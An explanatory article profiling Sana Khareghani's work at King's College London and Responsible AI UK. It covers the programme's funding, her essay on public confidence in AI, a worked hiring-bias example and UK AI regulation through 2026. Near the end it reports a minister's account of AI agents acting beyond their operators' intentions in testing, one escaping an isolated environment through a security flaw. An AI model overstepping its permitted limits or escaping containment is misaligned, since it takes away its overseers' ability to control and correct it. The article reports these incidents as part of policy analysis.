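# Sana Khareghani at King's College London and Responsible AI UK

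## Khareghani's posts after government and the programme behind them

Sana Khareghani, a specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) policy, was the first head of the UK government's Office for AI. The Office was a joint unit of the culture and digital ministry and the business ministry, and she ran it as a deputy director, according to CogX's conference speaker page, *Sana Khareghani*. Since leaving government, she has been a professor at King's College London and held several linked roles in Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a national programme that funds and connects research on responsible AI.

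*Professor Sana Khareghani*, a short biography on Responsible AI UK's website, describes Khareghani's earlier career in software engineering at large companies and start-ups, then in management consultancy, and then in the civil service, where Khareghani led the team that published the National AI Strategy. Khareghani is also a trustee of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity that studies how technology changes jobs, and a board member of Technovation, a non-profit that brings girls and women from under-represented communities into technology.

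### The chair at King's

Universities appoint professors of practice for their professional experience rather than a conventional career in academic research. Papers and citations, the usual measures of a professor, are therefore poor guides to what they have done.

Khareghani's chair is in the Department of Informatics, King's computer science department. The earliest mention of it on King's own pages is in a news item of 14 June 2023, King's College London's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023), which lists "Professor Sana Khareghani" in Informatics. Her full title, Professor of Practice, appears in King's College London's *King's delivers AI advice with Responsible AI UK* (2023), dated 6 December. Neither item gives a start date, so King's pages establish only that the appointment had begun by 14 June 2023.

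Kate Devlin, of the Department of Digital Humanities, leads King's involvement in RAi UK. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* places the work in Arts and Humanities and in the Digital Futures Institute. The university names Khareghani as one of four King's academics shaping the programme. The others are Devlin, Caitlin Bentley, who runs its skills work from Informatics, and the surgeon Prokar Dasgupta.

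### Who pays for RAi UK, and how much

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most government-backed research in the UK, designed the programme before choosing who would run it. Its funding call, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, which closed in February 2023, offered a single grant to a "leadership team" that would connect the country's scattered AI researchers and distribute money to others. UKRI wanted policy influence to be central to the results. It expected team members to have strong existing relationships with senior people in government, and it listed the Office for AI among the bodies that the winner should bring into partnership. Khareghani suited the specification because she had headed that office.

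Southampton leads the winning consortium of eight universities, and Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI there, is its chief executive. The other members are King's, University College London, Queen's University Belfast, Nottingham, Cambridge, Glasgow and Swansea. UKRI announced the result during London Tech Week in June 2023, in *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. RAi UK received £31 million of the £54 million, including £5 million for King's.

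Later documents give the programme's funding as £35 million, the figure RAi UK now uses, rather than the original £31 million. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* explains that UKRI added £4 million in May 2024 to support the programme's largest projects and two extra ones.

UKRI probably provided less than the £31 million announced, because that figure appears to include about £6 million from the universities. The call had offered only £25 million. UKRI pays 80% of a project's full economic cost, which covers staff, buildings and overheads as well as direct expenses, and the universities pay the rest. If £25 million is 80% of the cost, the full cost is £31.25 million. A funding notice from the University of Cambridge (2023) gives the call's total budget as £31.2 million, next to the same £25 million.

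UKRI's call set the programme to start on 1 May 2023 and end on 31 March 2028, with no spending after that. King's accordingly calls RAi UK a five-year programme. In May 2024 UKRI described it as running for four years, which does not match the terms of the call and is probably loose wording. On the call's dates, just under sixteen months of funding remained at the start of December 2026.

In the call, UKRI also planned to use the first two years to build links across all its disciplines and the last three mainly to fund research within the remit of its engineering and physical sciences council. Ramchurn still promised in Responsible AI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) to expand the programme's policy and public engagement from 2026, though that shift might have left less money for policy work. It is unclear what will happen after March 2028, but UKRI would presumably have to fund a successor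 to RAi UK from the £1.6 billion it has set aside for AI between 2026 and 2030.

### Five pillars, and how the money reaches projects

RAi UK divides its own staff and professors into five "pillars". Research and Innovation runs the funding competitions and looks after the winning projects. Skills develops training in responsible AI for schools, universities and workplaces. Equities sets the rules on diversity, inclusion and research conduct, and Ecosystem Coordination keeps RAi UK in touch with the other publicly funded AI programmes. Khareghani chairs Public Engagement, Outreach and Policy (the policy pillar), with Devlin as deputy. The earlier plan in the University of Southampton's *AI UK* had four strands, including policy and public engagement. It treated equality and inclusion as a principle for the whole programme rather than a separate strand.

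UKRI makes one grant to the RAi UK consortium, which distributes most of the money through its own competitions. According to Responsible AI UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), the team began by asking researchers, companies and officials what needed studying. It held 22 roundtables and, between June and October 2023, open meetings in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff. The consultation produced three themes: responsible use of AI in organisations and the economy, reducing harms while increasing benefits, and law and regulation across borders. RAi UK issued two smaller calls in July, during the consultation, and based its November call for its largest projects on the three themes. Outside researchers reviewed the proposals, and panels chose among them.

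There were four streams in the first year:

- Impact Accelerator projects took existing research and tried to get it into use quickly.
- International Partnerships paired British teams with research organisations abroad.
- Keystone projects were the large ones, with several disciplines and several years to work in.
- Satellite projects ran on the extra money from UKRI and dealt with productivity and with the public's voice in AI.

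The programme funded 23 projects from more than 370 applications. They involved researchers at 28 UK universities and more than 150 non-academic partner organisations. Three of the projects were keystones, two were satellites, and the other eighteen came from the two smaller streams.

The three keystone projects received the most money, about £3.5 million each. Marion Oswald at Northumbria University leads a study of what happens when police and courts rely on AI outputs that are only probable. Maria Liakata's team at Queen Mary University of London works on the limits of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) in medicine and law. Simone Stumpf's team at Glasgow is building tools that let people without technical training audit an AI system for harm.

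The annual report puts the funding RAi UK had handed out by the end of that year at £14.6 million in one place, over £15 million in Ramchurn's foreword and over £17 million in its opening summary. Some of the gap may come from six skills projects that had won funding but had not started, though the report does not reconcile the figures. The portfolio has since grown, and the 2025 report lists 28 research projects. Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants* announced a later, much smaller round for short collaborations.

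Khareghani chaired the pillar that takes findings to policymakers and the public. The Research and Innovation pillar, under Joel Fischer of Nottingham and Matt Jones of Swansea, ran the competitions, and the project teams did the research, so none of these totals measures Khareghani's own work.

### The titles, and which ones are current

Khareghani's titles in RAi UK vary between sources, and some seem to be different names for one job. Khareghani was called "AI policy lead" by 3 October 2023, when CompTIA, an IT trade association, used the title in a conference programme. That December, King's wrote that Khareghani led on policy and public engagement. In the first annual report, Khareghani's formal title is chair of the Public Engagement, Outreach and Policy pillar, and Khareghani also leads a working group on AI, law and governance.

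The deputy chairmanship is a separate, newer post. RAi UK nominally had an Ambassadors Council from its first year, chaired by the Southampton computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall, and launched it as the International Ambassadors Council in October 2025. Its members are senior figures from several countries who are meant to connect the programme with institutions abroad. Hall and Khareghani co-chaired the first meeting.

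Both roles appear to have lasted into the second half of 2026. Responsible AI UK still listed Khareghani as deputy chair of the council on 20 November 2026. The latest dated evidence for the policy pillar role is from 1 August 2026, when a second Responsible AI UK profile, also titled *Professor Sana Khareghani*, listed the chairmanship and the King's professorship as current. The programme was still active in mid-November, when it was advertising a national research symposium for later that month and a meeting of all its members for January 2027.

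### Responsible AI and AI safety

When the award became public in June 2023, Khareghani welcomed it as a chance to join up and show the world the advances the UK was making in "AI safety research and application". The wording is odd for a programme with "responsible AI" in its name, since "AI safety" and "responsible AI" are usually associated with different communities and concerns.

UKRI had left the meaning of responsible AI partly open. In its call, it made defining the term one of the programme's early tasks and warned that the definition might differ between fields. It also wanted to distinguish the term from "responsible research and innovation", an older phrase for the checks that apply to research in any discipline. The first annual report comes closest to a definition in its goal of wide acceptance that AI must benefit everyone and must not cause harm or unfairly disadvantage people.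 Southampton's project summary adds that the approach should acknowledge possible harms and reduce them "for diverse societies". In *AI for Everybody*, an essay for King's, Khareghani names fairness, accountability and transparency and wants them built in from the design stage, starting with how developers collect their data. Taken together, these descriptions present responsible AI as designing, building, using and governing AI with attention throughout to those three qualities and the effects on people.

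When RAi UK's skills team asked 21 reviewers to examine publicly available training materials on responsible AI, they found that the materials seldom defined the term and often treated it as another name for AI ethics.

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have mostly used "AI safety" in a narrower sense. It concerns severe harm from AI systems, especially the most capable ones, known as frontier AI. For example, a model might help someone build a weapon or act against the intentions of the people running it. The UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was about frontier AI. In December 2023, King's reported that RAi UK had helped found the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit, to widen the discussion beyond it.

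The policing keystone shows where the emphasis differs. Suppose a facial recognition tool produces a probable match, and everyone treats it as certain by the time it reaches a courtroom. An innocent person may go to prison, even if the tool is not especially powerful and worked exactly as its makers intended. The fault lies in how people passed the result along and in who had the power to question it. Responsible AI covers these problems, which a test of a frontier model's dangerous abilities would miss.

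Even so, the overlap is large. In its call, UKRI asked for AI that is "secure, safe, reliable" and that people can investigate when it fails, goals that safety researchers share. One of the first 23 projects is about regulation for safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure or kill. Ramchurn was a senior adviser, mainly on sustainability, to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about 100 experts jointly assessed the risks from advanced AI. RAi UK has also moved closer to the frontier debate. In September 2026 its website carried an article on assessing frontier models, by Aled Lloyd Owen with Ramchurn, Hall and the deputy chief executive, Gina Neff. Khareghani is not a named author.

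The wording of June 2023 may simply reflect its timing. Ministers were preparing the summit, and the science secretary, Chloe Smith, mentioned it when she welcomed the same package of grants. One sentence in a press release is weak evidence for a view about terminology, and Khareghani's later statements for RAi UK use the programme's own vocabulary. In December 2023 she spoke of a "Responsible AI Ecosystem" and of giving policymakers advice based on science while the benefits and risks of AI were so uncertain. By the launch of the council in October 2025 she was calling responsible AI "all encompassing, end-to-end". Safety would then be one part of responsible AI, which is probably also the best reading of the earlier remark.

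## The essay "AI for Everybody" and the case for public confidence

Khareghani's main argument about the public is in the King's College London essay *AI for Everybody*. According to the college's *Reimagining AI Futures* page, the essay accompanies the fourth episode of a Department of Informatics video series. Neither page is dated, but the essay is probably from 2023 or soon after, because it gives Khareghani's title as Professor of Practice and expresses amazement at what ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had learned within months.

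Three conference listings give Khareghani's biography but don't describe her views or what she said. CompTIA gave her a 45-minute slot in London on 3 October 2023. CogX Festival listed her for its event at London's O2 on 12–14 September, probably in the same year. MBRF, the Dubai foundation behind the Knowledge Summit, listed her at some point after she joined RAi UK.

### The argument

The essay opens with a line from *Jurassic Park* about scientists so keen to see whether they could do something that they never asked whether they should. Khareghani wants AI developers to ask whether the world needs a model before they design it and, if they go ahead, to build in fairness, accountability and transparency from the start.

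Khareghani argues that AI could make work far more productive, but that the size of the gain depends on how many people adopt it. She expects people to do so if they are confident that they understand the technology, that it is safe and responsible, and that it helps with problems they have. She thinks the people in charge of AI have explained it badly and involved civil society too little in creating it. She says government, industry and AI experts have to communicate better and involve more people. Otherwise, she expects adoption and its benefits to be limited.

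### The hiring model

Khareghani's one concrete example, two sentences long, is a model that sorts job applications and has learned from records with few women in them. Unless "active steps" correct the bias, she writes, the model will reinforce inequality in the labour market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) cites a real case, a 2018 Reuters report that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women. But a shortage of women in the data does not always make a model unfair, and one obvious remedy is probably illegal. Some invented numbers help illustrate both points.

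| Invented example | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Past applicants whom managers hired | 270 (30%) | 15 (15%) |
| New applicants | 100 | 100 |
| New applicants who would do the job well | 30 | 30 |
| New applicants whom the model picks for 30 interviews | 20 | 10 |

Suppose the women who applied in the past were as good as the men, but managers hired them at half the rate. Developers train a model to predict whom the managers would have hired. The model learns that applications that looked like a woman's were half as likely to succeed, so it gives similar new applications lower scores. Even if everyone it invites is well qualified, a good male candidate has a two-in-three chance of an interview, while an equally good woman has a one-in-three chance. Deleting the applicant's sex from the records won't solve this, because other details reveal it, such as a women's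 football team or a gap for maternity leave.

Suppose the managers had been fair and had hired 30 of the 100 women. Women would still make up only a tenth of past hires, but there would be no general basis for the model to score them lower. It might assess women less accurately, because it would learn from 30 successful women and 270 successful men, and it could misjudge career paths that are more common among women. A cruder tool that scored people by their resemblance to past hires could still favour men. Developers need to know which problem they have before they choose a remedy.

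If the past decisions were biased, developers can reweight the records. Counting each of the 15 hired women twice, and each of the 85 rejected women as about 0.82 of a record, gives women the same 30% hiring rate as men. This assumes that the women were as good as the men, which developers cannot confirm from the hiring records. They could also train the model to predict something other than a manager's decision, such as a score on a relevant skills test. If the data has too few examples of women, developers need to collect more. Or they could leave the model unchanged and lower the pass mark for women until 15 of each sex are invited. Whatever they do, they should check how equally qualified men and women fare before and after launch.

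The lower pass mark is the step most likely to break the law. The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of their sex, whether they are men or women. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a rule applies to everyone but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An employer using the uncorrected model would have to meet that test.

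The Act does allow some "positive action", such as proportionate steps to encourage women to apply. When hiring, employers may favour a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified one, but not as a blanket policy. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated everyone who passed its interview as equally qualified and then favoured candidates from under-represented groups. An employer who treated everyone above a certain model score as equal could lose for the same reason. Improving the data or the target is safer, because it aims to hold every applicant to one standard. Reweighting by sex may still carry some legal risk, since Parliament wrote the Act with human recruiters in mind.

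### Use has grown, and so has concern

Khareghani's prediction about adoption has not held up well for chatbots. In November 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents and found that 40% had ever used a large language model. DSIT (2026), the government's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 56% had used AI that writes or speaks like a human in the previous three months. The questions differ, but DSIT's was stricter because it counted only recent use, so the growth is probably real. ONS, the national statistics office, found that reported AI use among firms with at least ten employees also rose, from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026.

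But public opinion of AI became less favourable. In June 2026, 38% of the 3,510 adults in an ONS survey thought AI brought more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally rose from 14% in November 2023 to 27% in June 2026.

RAi UK and King's found a smaller shift in their own survey of 2,055 adults, also from June 2026 (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, *AI: the growing UK pushback*, 2026). In that survey, 52% saw more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023 (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026). A four-point change is only just larger than chance would produce with samples of about this size. ONS probably got a lower figure because it let people answer that risks and benefits were equal, and 43% did.

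Trust was higher on some measures, though. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat to give accurate information on subjects such as health, elections and legal matters. The sample may overstate trust, since they recruited it online, 59% had degrees and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Even so, trust in chatbots' answers is much higher than trust in institutions' use of AI. Only 4% of people in the ONS survey would trust AI with decisions in government, and 32% would not trust it with any task. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported that 40% of more than 2,000 adults polled for the innovation charity Nesta trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly.

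Khareghani's link does appear when surveys compare people at a single moment. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) drew on a mid-2025 survey of 3,727 adults. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it mainly as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. But the institute accepts that people may use AI because they trust it, or come to trust it because they use it.

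Lack of trust in what AI produces was the most common barrier to using it in the Blair institute's survey, at 38%. In DSIT's survey, people who did not use generative AI most often said they preferred to do things without it (44%). Fewer cited worries about privacy or security (33%), not knowing enough about AI (32%), or worries about accuracy (31%). ONS found that cost and lack of expertise held businesses back more often than employees' concerns did.

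The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the argument. Distrust has not stopped most people from trying AI, but it keeps some away and leads others to limit their use. In the King's survey, 42% of adults said they deliberately do so, most often because of concerns about data privacy and security. Distrust may matter more for high-stakes uses, where people trust AI much less. Khareghani's other condition, that AI should help with problems people have, seems better supported. In DSIT's online sample, 65% of generative AI users said they used it to save time. People seem willing to use a tool that worries them if it is useful enough.

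Some AI adoption needs no public confidence. When a bank or government department adopts AI, the people it assesses usually have no say and may not know. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, only 18% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. In the King's survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

### Communication, and whether a system deserves trust

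Khareghani's call for clearer communication and a larger role for civil society has some support from Public Voices in AI, one of RAi UK's two satellite projects. Helen Kennedy of the University of Sheffield led the project, which ran for a year from April 2024 and included the survey of 3,513 people. Her partners were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, University College London and Elgon Social Research, according to the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*. At the start, the university announced that the project would also offer up to £195,000 for participatory work with groups whom AI harms or whom its developers overlook.

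The University of Sheffield later reported that the £1 million project found that people overwhelmingly wanted to understand AI better but felt excluded. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), members of the public who took part asked the government to inform people about AI and pointed to national education programmes abroad. They had already helped researchers design a cartoon strip that explained the basics. This supports Khareghani's complaint about poor communication, but it is not evidence that better-informed people would use AI more.

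People want more than information. In the project's survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions. Khareghani argues elsewhere that regulation helps adoption, but "AI for Everybody" mostly proposes talking and listening as the remedy for low confidence.

But the public can have confidence in a system that is unsafe. The firm with the biased hiring model could win applicants' trust with a friendly video and still reject good female candidates. Distrust can also be justified. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public overall. Researchers have found facial recognition systems that classify white men's faces more accurately than those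 of darker-skinned women. Police forces should fix faults like this before they try to reassure the public.

The Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption, calls the proper goal "justified trust" and says that marketing or persuasion alone cannot produce it. Khareghani would probably agree, since she puts responsible design before communication. But her reason for communicating is that it leads to adoption, and an organisation that wants more users benefits from their confidence even when it hasn't earned that confidence.

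### The Global South and the environment

Khareghani is also concerned about who gets left out of AI and about its effect on the environment. She writes that many countries in the Global South have more urgent problems, such as security, poverty and health. Funding for AI and access to the digital platforms that generate training data are also uneven. If only a minority of the world's people help design AI or appear in the data, she expects AI to solve that minority's problems. She wants the UK to take an active role in international collaborations that would include more people in AI.

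Enock and Margetts cite an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026, with uptake concentrated in middle- and high-income countries. Khareghani's point is more about who builds AI systems, a question RAi UK took up in a 2025 paper on low- and middle-income countries. RAi UK's Amplify project is an example of how a wider group of people could help build them. According to Responsible AI UK, Simon Robinson's team at Swansea worked with partners in India on a toolkit for speech recognition in minority languages, and people without technical training can help develop it.

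Khareghani says, without giving figures, that large models and the data behind them add to carbon emissions, and proposes that developers match the scale of a system to the problem. For the hiring firm, that might mean using a small statistical model to score a few job-related facts, rather than a large language model to read every CV. MusicRAI, a project led by Nick Bryan-Kinns at the University of the Arts London, made a similar case for generating music with small datasets and low-resource models, mainly because mainstream systems favour Western music. The approach could also save energy.

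Matching scale to the problem is harder with a general-purpose model. ChatGPT was not built for a single problem, and its makers could not have listed all its uses in advance. Khareghani's opening question, whether the world needs a system, is harder to answer for the same reason.

### Is responsible AI too vague?

When RAi UK launched its ambassadors council in 2025, Khareghani said that responsible AI needed the participation of "every single one of us". A sceptic would reply that a duty on everyone makes no one in particular responsible. In the essay, she names universities, government and industry as the bodies making AI responsible in the UK, but she gives no standard for judging whether any of them has failed. Her terms can also conflict. Fairness, for example, could mean inviting equal numbers of men and women to interview or using the same pass mark for everyone, and a hiring firm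 may not be able to do both.

The best reply is that narrower rules develop from broad principles. The Equality Act turns fairness in hiring into duties that a rejected applicant can enforce at a tribunal. Within RAi UK, Babak Akhgar's team at Sheffield Hallam University consulted policing specialists and the public and drew up 12 principles of accountability for police use of AI. The team then turned them into step-by-step guidance and an assessment tool, which gives police forces a specific standard they can fall short of, unlike a general call to be responsible.

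That addresses the criticism of vagueness better than the criticism that nobody is bound. Akhgar's team cannot make a police force use the tool or act on the result. That takes legal power, and in the essay Khareghani leaves it to government, which she describes as shaping the regulation that will put responsible AI guidelines in place.

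## Khareghani's account of how the UK set out to regulate AI

Khareghani had helped to plan that regulation. She looked back on the work in *How the UK set out to regulate AI* (Khareghani, 2024), a short article for the journal of the Foundation for Science and Technology, a charity that brings scientists, politicians and businesses together to discuss policy. The article covers the origins of the AI regulation white paper, in which the government proposed that existing regulators apply common principles to AI in their own sectors.

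### Do companies need clear rules before they use AI?

Khareghani argues that AI can't be adopted "without appropriate regulation in place". She writes that companies won't innovate without clear guidelines, because nobody wants to be the person who made a change without the regulator's support. For instance, a hospital manager might get little credit for buying a tool that speeds up diagnosis, but most of the blame if using it turns out to be illegal.

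Her evidence is the financial sandbox. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a new product on real customers under its supervision, usually for a limited time and on a small scale. The regulator may relax a rule for the test or tell the firm how the existing rules apply. A regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), created the UK's financial sandbox and opened it in 2016, though Khareghani credits the government with creating financial sandboxes.

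The early results were fairly good. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms that entered went on to raise about 15% more capital than firms that did not. They thought this was partly because regulatory costs or uncertainty were lower, which fits Khareghani's argument. But the FCA chose which firms to admit, so those firms may have been more promising anyway, and extra investment doesn't show that customers were better off.

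The sandbox is also an awkward comparison because finance already had detailed rules in 2016, and firms wanted help with them or temporary relief from them. Someone who thinks regulation holds back innovation could cite the same scheme.

Khareghani puts her claim too strongly. The ONS figures show that many more firms have taken up AI since 2023, without a general AI law. But data protection, equality and product safety law already applied to those firms, and uncertainty may well have stopped some riskier projects. Farmer and Parker (2021) had already made a more defensible version of the argument in *Regulate to innovate*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They thought the UK needed clear rules to adopt AI in ways that benefit people and society, which is a weaker claim than that it needed such rules to adopt AI at all.

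### The plan, and which parts came from Khareghani's team

Khareghani says that conversations with regulators and other advisers led her team to context-specific regulation, which means regulating AI according to where and how people use it. For example, software that finds patterns in images might sort holiday photos or look for tumours, and only the second use needs a medical regulator.

The plan was also risk-based, with the most scrutiny where AI could do the most harm, and proportionate, so that the burden on a company matched the risk. It had to be adaptable and coherent, which for Khareghani meant simple, clear and predictable. She wanted regulators to coordinate so that they could help each other and everyone would know where each regulator's responsibilities ended.

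Ministers published the white paper on 29 March 2023, after Khareghani had left government. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) has five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems work reliably, and the organisations responsible keep checking them for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people can find out when an organisation uses AI and get an explanation that suits the level of risk.
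- Fairness: AI does not undermine people's legal rights or discriminate against them unfairly.
- Accountability and governance: it is clear who is responsible for a system at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: people can challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

Khareghani claims only the "outline framework" for her team, and her wording suggests she had the July 2022 version in mind. The UK government's policy paper from that month, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, proposed a framework that was context-specific, risk-based, coherent, proportionate and adaptable, the same terms that Khareghani uses. Its six principles also listed safe use and technical security separately, as her article does. By March 2023 ministers had merged those two and chosen a different set of adjectives, including "trustworthy" and "collaborative". Her article is therefore probably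 a better guide to the 2022 plan than to the white paper, although the match doesn't show who wrote which part.

The 2022 paper proposed only a small coordination layer. After critics asked for more, ministers added central functions to monitor risks, look for gaps between regulators and judge whether the system was working. They also promised an AI sandbox, which Sir Patrick Vallance had recommended in a review of regulation. They expected eventually to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles. Khareghani mentions neither the AI sandbox nor the duty.

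She writes that the "Digital Regulation Coordination Forum" came out of this work, but it is called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and is older than the plan. The competition, data and communications regulators set it up in July 2020 to help online services work well for consumers and businesses, according to Ofcom's *UK regulators join forces to ensure online services work well* (2020). The FCA became a full member in April 2021, according to the government's page on *The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*. In the white paper, ministers cited the forum as an example of existing cooperation. They later used it to deliver part of the AI plan, which may explain the mistake.

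### A tool that reads medical scans

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that flags possible lung cancer on chest scans. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats the tool as a medical device because its maker intends it to help diagnose disease. The company must show that the tool is safe and performs as claimed, and must report serious problems once hospitals start using it.

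The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, oversees how the scans are used. They are health data, which the law protects more strictly than most personal information. The company needs a legal basis for training the tool on old scans, and the hospitals need one for running it on new patients. Patients also have a right to know how organisations use their data. If the tool alone decided who got a follow-up appointment, patients would have further rights, including the right to ask for a human review.

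The two regulators' duties overlap if the tool works worse for some patients. Say it finds 90 of every 100 cancers in men but only 75 of every 100 in women. The MHRA would see a problem with safety and performance, while the ICO could see unfair use of personal data. To find the fault, the company needs to know each patient's sex and later diagnosis. The MHRA has reason to want thorough records, but data protection law allows the company to collect and keep only what it needs. The company can meet both demands if the regulators give it consistent advice.

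In the white paper, ministers cited medical devices as a success. The MHRA had published a plan for AI and software in 2022 and planned to work with the ICO on patients' data and trust. Since 2024, the MHRA has also run its own sandbox for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock.

But neither regulator settles who pays when the tool misses a cancer and the radiologist relies on it. Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist, raised a similar problem in evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that machines have long suggested how to read a heart trace, and that the doctor remains responsible because doctors learn how the machine works and where it fails. He was unsure how to divide responsibility when nobody can explain how an algorithm reached its answer. For now, a court would have to decide who pays under the ordinary law of negligence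 and product liability.

A different gap appears if the radiologist uploads the scan to a general-purpose chatbot. The MHRA's rules depend on what a product's maker intends it to do, and the chatbot's maker may never have offered it for diagnosis. The ICO can still act on the misuse of patient data, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot can read a scan.

### Missing regulators, weak regulators and general-purpose models

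Medicine makes the approach look stronger than it is because medicine has a regulator with real powers. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK has no regulator for AI in employment and recruitment, or in large parts of the public sector such as benefits and tax. Education regulators have no explicit responsibility for technology in schools. With the biased hiring model in Khareghani's essay, the ICO can examine how the firm uses applicants' data, but no employment regulator checks the model before the firm uses it.

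Ministers had accepted in the white paper that some risks fall in the gaps between regulators' remits. They wanted a central team to look for these gaps, but ruled out a new AI regulator because existing regulators know their sectors best. That is a good reason to let the MHRA judge a cancer tool, but it doesn't apply to sectors that have no regulator.

Other critics doubt that the existing regulators can do the job. In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* made 18 recommendations for strengthening the plan. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises the approach as adaptable, but warns that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise. Sarah Kiden, the human rights lead for Khareghani's own programme, RAi UK, told the parliamentary committee much the same about regulators' skills.

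The government replied with money and guidance. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to the consultation on the white paper, announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI expertise. That is about a third of RAi UK's original award, and several regulators had to share it. The money did not give regulators new powers. The "due regard" duty would only have required them to consider the principles, without giving them powers such as the right to demand a company's training data.

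General-purpose models are the hardest case. In the white paper, ministers argued that risk depends on use, since a chatbot is less dangerous when summarising an article than when giving medical advice. That is true, but a fault in one model can reach hospitals, banks and schools at the same time. Each regulator sees only the part of the problem in its own sector, and none oversees the developer.

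By February 2024 ministers had largely accepted this. In their response they made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems, while sector regulators would continue to govern how people use them. But they wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

### What happened to the plan

In the same response, the UK government asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. It also announced a pilot AI and Digital Hub, through which the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum would advise innovators. The hub was an advice service rather than the sandbox in the white paper.

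Labour won the general election that July. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* notes. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* reports that the new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme but didn't name a bill. Officials then worked on a bill that, according to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and given more independence to the AI Safety Institute, the government's team for testing advanced models.

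The government turned its attention to growth instead. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and agreed to take them forward. The plan kept the sector-based approach and recommended more funding for regulators' AI skills, but also recommended that regulators report every year on how they had helped AI-driven growth. In October 2025 Birtwistle told the parliamentary committee that the plan set ambitious goals for adoption but included little on reducing risks. He had heard by then that the consultation on the AI bill had slipped to the following year.

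The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's next programme of legislation, had no AI bill either, but it did include a Regulating for Growth Bill. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that the bill would give sandboxes a legal basis across the economy, letting businesses test AI products while the authorities temporarily relaxed existing rules. Bacudo (2026), in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*, adds that departments would gain powers to revise or repeal rules they thought outdated. Sandboxes have therefore lasted better than the principles as a basis for legislation.

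Incidents involving the most capable models then put more pressure on the government to act. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament about several cases that summer in which AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). One had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. All the incidents began in testing or development, and he thought existing best practice would almost certainly have prevented them. He cited £115 million in funding for work on AI and biological threats and for responding to incidents with AI agents, far more than the £10 million for regulators in 2024.

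Ministers seemed unsure whether to legislate. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Narayan did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan had argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, but a lawyer told Breese this was an overstatement. Within days, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) quoted Narayan promising to legislate "wherever necessary".

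On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. It could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on the developer's model.

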